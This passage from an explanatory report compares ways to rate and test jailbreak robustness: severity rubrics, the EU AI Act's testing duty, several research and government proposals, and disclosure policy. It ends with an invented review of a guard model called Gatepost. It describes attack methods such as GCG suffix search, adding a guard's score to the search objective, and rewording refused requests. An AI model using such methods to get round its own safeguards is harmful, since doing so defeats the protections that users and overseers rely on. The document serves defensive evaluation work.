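| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run it and get an automated attack |
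| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the others can change the rating. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

Anthropic had published a similar draft a few months earlier. One of its examples shows how a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. In the example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been rated severe that month, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain, which makes its overall rating zero.

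Neither scale measures robustness. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests but gives attackers only what they could already get would rate low. One that took a team months to find could still rate high if it made the model far better at hacking. Ease of discovery comes closest to robustness, but it describes one jailbreak and doesn't measure how many others exist. The score for it can also change while the product stays the same. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0 for discoverability, and the same jailbreak gets the top score once it is public.

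Severity ratings help a company decide what to fix first, and let it discuss a jailbreak with a government in agreed terms. Someone who wants to know whether a defence works needs the attack success rate and the attacker's budget, as well as the severity of the jailbreaks that succeeded.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the only legal duty in this group. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show how they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

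METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for developers based mainly on this chapter, but cautions that the sample may not fully match the code. In an earlier version, the developer commits to independent external assessments before and after the model goes on the market, and to publishing its framework and model reports.

"Adversarial testing" can mean anything from running a list of old prompts to months of work by informed experts. A reader who learns that a company has met its legal duty still has to find out what kind of testing it did.

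### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the EU code, which gets its legal force from the Act. The other proposals are binding only if a company adopts them or a customer writes them into a contract. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls "a floor, not a ceiling", is also voluntary. A dash in the table means that the body's checklist, recommendations or summary sets no requirement on that point.

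| Proposal | Attacker's knowledge | Access | Budget | Human testing | Independence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Everything except easily replaced secrets | White-box, to the whole defence | Enough that more steps don't help | – | Outsiders can check the released code | Code, trained models and attack settings |
| Nasr and colleagues | Details of every defence, at least for companies' human testers | Stated for each test | Large | Yes, including by the designers | Easy for outsiders to attack | Code and a simple way to query the defence |
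| AISI | The company states its assumptions | The whole system or its components | – | One accepted kind of evidence | Third parties gather or assess evidence | Justification shared with third parties, perhaps published with redactions |
| GovAI | – | Each major version of the product | Report how easily people can bypass the safeguards | – | – | Benchmark results, false positives and reassessments |
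| MLCommons | Nothing about the system's internals | Black-box | One prompt per attack | – | Other organisations can reproduce the test | Documented methods for generating attacks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not set, because the jailbreak already exists | Counts towards ease of discovery | Counts towards ease of discovery | – | – | – |

The budget column is the weakest, because none of the checklists, recommendations or summaries compared here sets a minimum number of queries or working hours for a whole test. Nasr and colleagues come closest to an overall figure, with a threshold of 24 hours on a GPU cluster. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per example, but only for one check that attacks with random noise. Two companies could therefore follow the same recommendations, one with two days of red teaming and the other with six months.

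Carlini and colleagues' checklist suits a claim that a defence is robust in general, while AISI's process suits a claim that a particular product stops particular attackers. A company can use both by naming the attackers it expects and then testing what happens if one of them learns how the defence works.

### Who should learn the details

Carlini and colleagues want designers to release their code and trained models so that testers don't have to rebuild the defences. In the retest of the defences from ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Without the code, an outsider may also be unable to tell why an attack failed, as happened with JBShield's adaptive test.

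Attackers can also use a defence's published paper and code, as in the informed search against MELON, a prompt injection defence. The risk from publishing is small for a researcher whose defence nobody uses yet, but it could be large for a company with millions of users.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a company can disclose some things and withhold others. It can report how many people attacked the product, what they knew, how long they worked and how often they succeeded, which is most of what readers need and helps attackers very little. Publishing the defence's design helps both readers and attackers. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers most, particularly against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

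Nasr and colleagues published their methods and shortened examples of successful attacks. They accept that people could misuse the attacks, but argue that without capable public tools, companies would deploy defences that only appear robust.

For a commercial product, confidential access is probably the best way to let informed attackers test a defence without revealing its details to everyone else. AISI has voluntary collaborations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. The weakness is that the company decides who gets access, and the public learns only what the company and the testers publish. A redacted version of AISI's justification would help if it removed only the attack texts and still reported the testers' access, hours and failures.

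Bounty programmes reach more people, but their non-disclosure agreements keep results from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements may also prevent a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models from warning the other companies. Where Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta have vulnerability programmes, those programmes exclude jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep non-disclosure agreements but narrow them to full prompts and harmful outputs. Once the company had fixed the problem, or a set period had passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Companies would also publish their severity rubrics and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

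In the longer run, they want a third party to collect reports, grade them by one rubric, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics after an embargo. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the center, although companies don't have to respond.

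Google objects that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google's objection is some reason not to set a fixed deadline, since a patch for one prompt may leave many variants working. But it is a poor reason to have no way to report jailbreaks, because a company can't start fixing a weakness it doesn't know about.

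Confidential access provides the informed test that a robustness claim needs. Embargoes and a clearing house address jailbreaks that people have already found. They would make "no known universal jailbreak" more meaningful by removing one reason that a jailbreak someone has found might stay unknown to others.

### Reviewing an invented defence

Gatepost is an invented guard model that screens prompts for an open chat model. Its designers report a 1% ASR on a public attack set and no successes for unmodified GCG on 50 requests, and conclude that Gatepost is "robust to jailbreaks". A reviewer could ask the following questions, whose answers are also invented.

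1. Which attacker is the claim about? The paper has no threat model, so nobody can say what result would refute it. The reviewer should ask for one before checking anything else.
2. What happens with the guard switched off? Of the 500 public prompts, 20 succeed without Gatepost and 5 with it. The model was already refusing 96% of them, so the evidence about the guard comes from just 20 prompts, of which it stopped 15.
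3. Had the guard seen the prompts before? Its training data include 300 of the 500. Among the 20 prompts that worked on the bare model, Gatepost missed 1 of the 12 familiar ones and 4 of the 8 unfamiliar ones. Eight prompts are too few to give a precise rate (the 95% interval runs from 22% to 78%), but "4 of 8" is a better guide to new jailbreaks than "1%".
4. What was GCG searching for? It looked only for suffixes that make the model comply, and its objective ignored the guard. It found working suffixes for 30 of the 50 requests, and Gatepost blocked all 30. That is a real success, but a simple perplexity filter can often catch the same gibberish. Sampling error alone also leaves room for an ASR of up to 7.1%.
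5. Has anyone designed an attack for Gatepost? Nobody has. The procedure for fitting an attack to a defence suggests adding the guard's score to the search objective, and a person who has read the paper could spend a day rewording refused requests.
6. Who graded the replies? An LLM did, and nobody checked its decisions. People could read the 5 successes and 100 of the failures in a few hours.
7. How many harmless prompts does the guard block? The paper gives 2%, but the designers measured this at a more lenient threshold than the one they used for the attacks. They need to measure both at the same threshold.
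8. Which uses do the results cover? Every prompt was a single message in English, a limitation that Beyer and colleagues list among the common faults of safety datasets, and the designers tried only one chat model. A company that serves other languages or uses another model would need its own test.
9. Can anyone else repeat the test? The designers released their code but not the guard's weights, so an outsider would have to train a new guard and hope that it behaves the same way.

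The fifth question matters most. Better answers to the others would make the existing figures more accurate, but those figures would still cover only uninformed attackers. Earlier cases such as JBShield give a reason to doubt that Gatepost would withstand informed attackers, but they involved other defences. The reviewer should call Gatepost untested against informed attackers rather than broken.

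The strongest claim that the evidence allows is roughly this:

> In its designers' tests on one open model, Gatepost cut the number of successful prompts from 20 to 5 in a public set of 500. The prompts were single messages in English, and 300 of them were in Gatepost's training data. Standard GCG, in a search that ignored Gatepost, found working suffixes for 30 of 50 requests, and Gatepost blocked those suffixes. An LLM graded the replies without human checks. Nobody has tested Gatepost against attackers who know how it works or who adapt to its refusals, and its false refusal rate at the threshold used in these tests is unknown.

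Suppose the designers then give three outside testers the paper, the code and the weights for 40 hours each, and the testers together get past the guard on 12 of 50 new requests. The reported ASR rises from 1% to 24%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 37%. This result would justify a much more useful claim, even if some reviewers saw it as worse, because a buyer would know roughly what three skilled people could do to the guard in a week.
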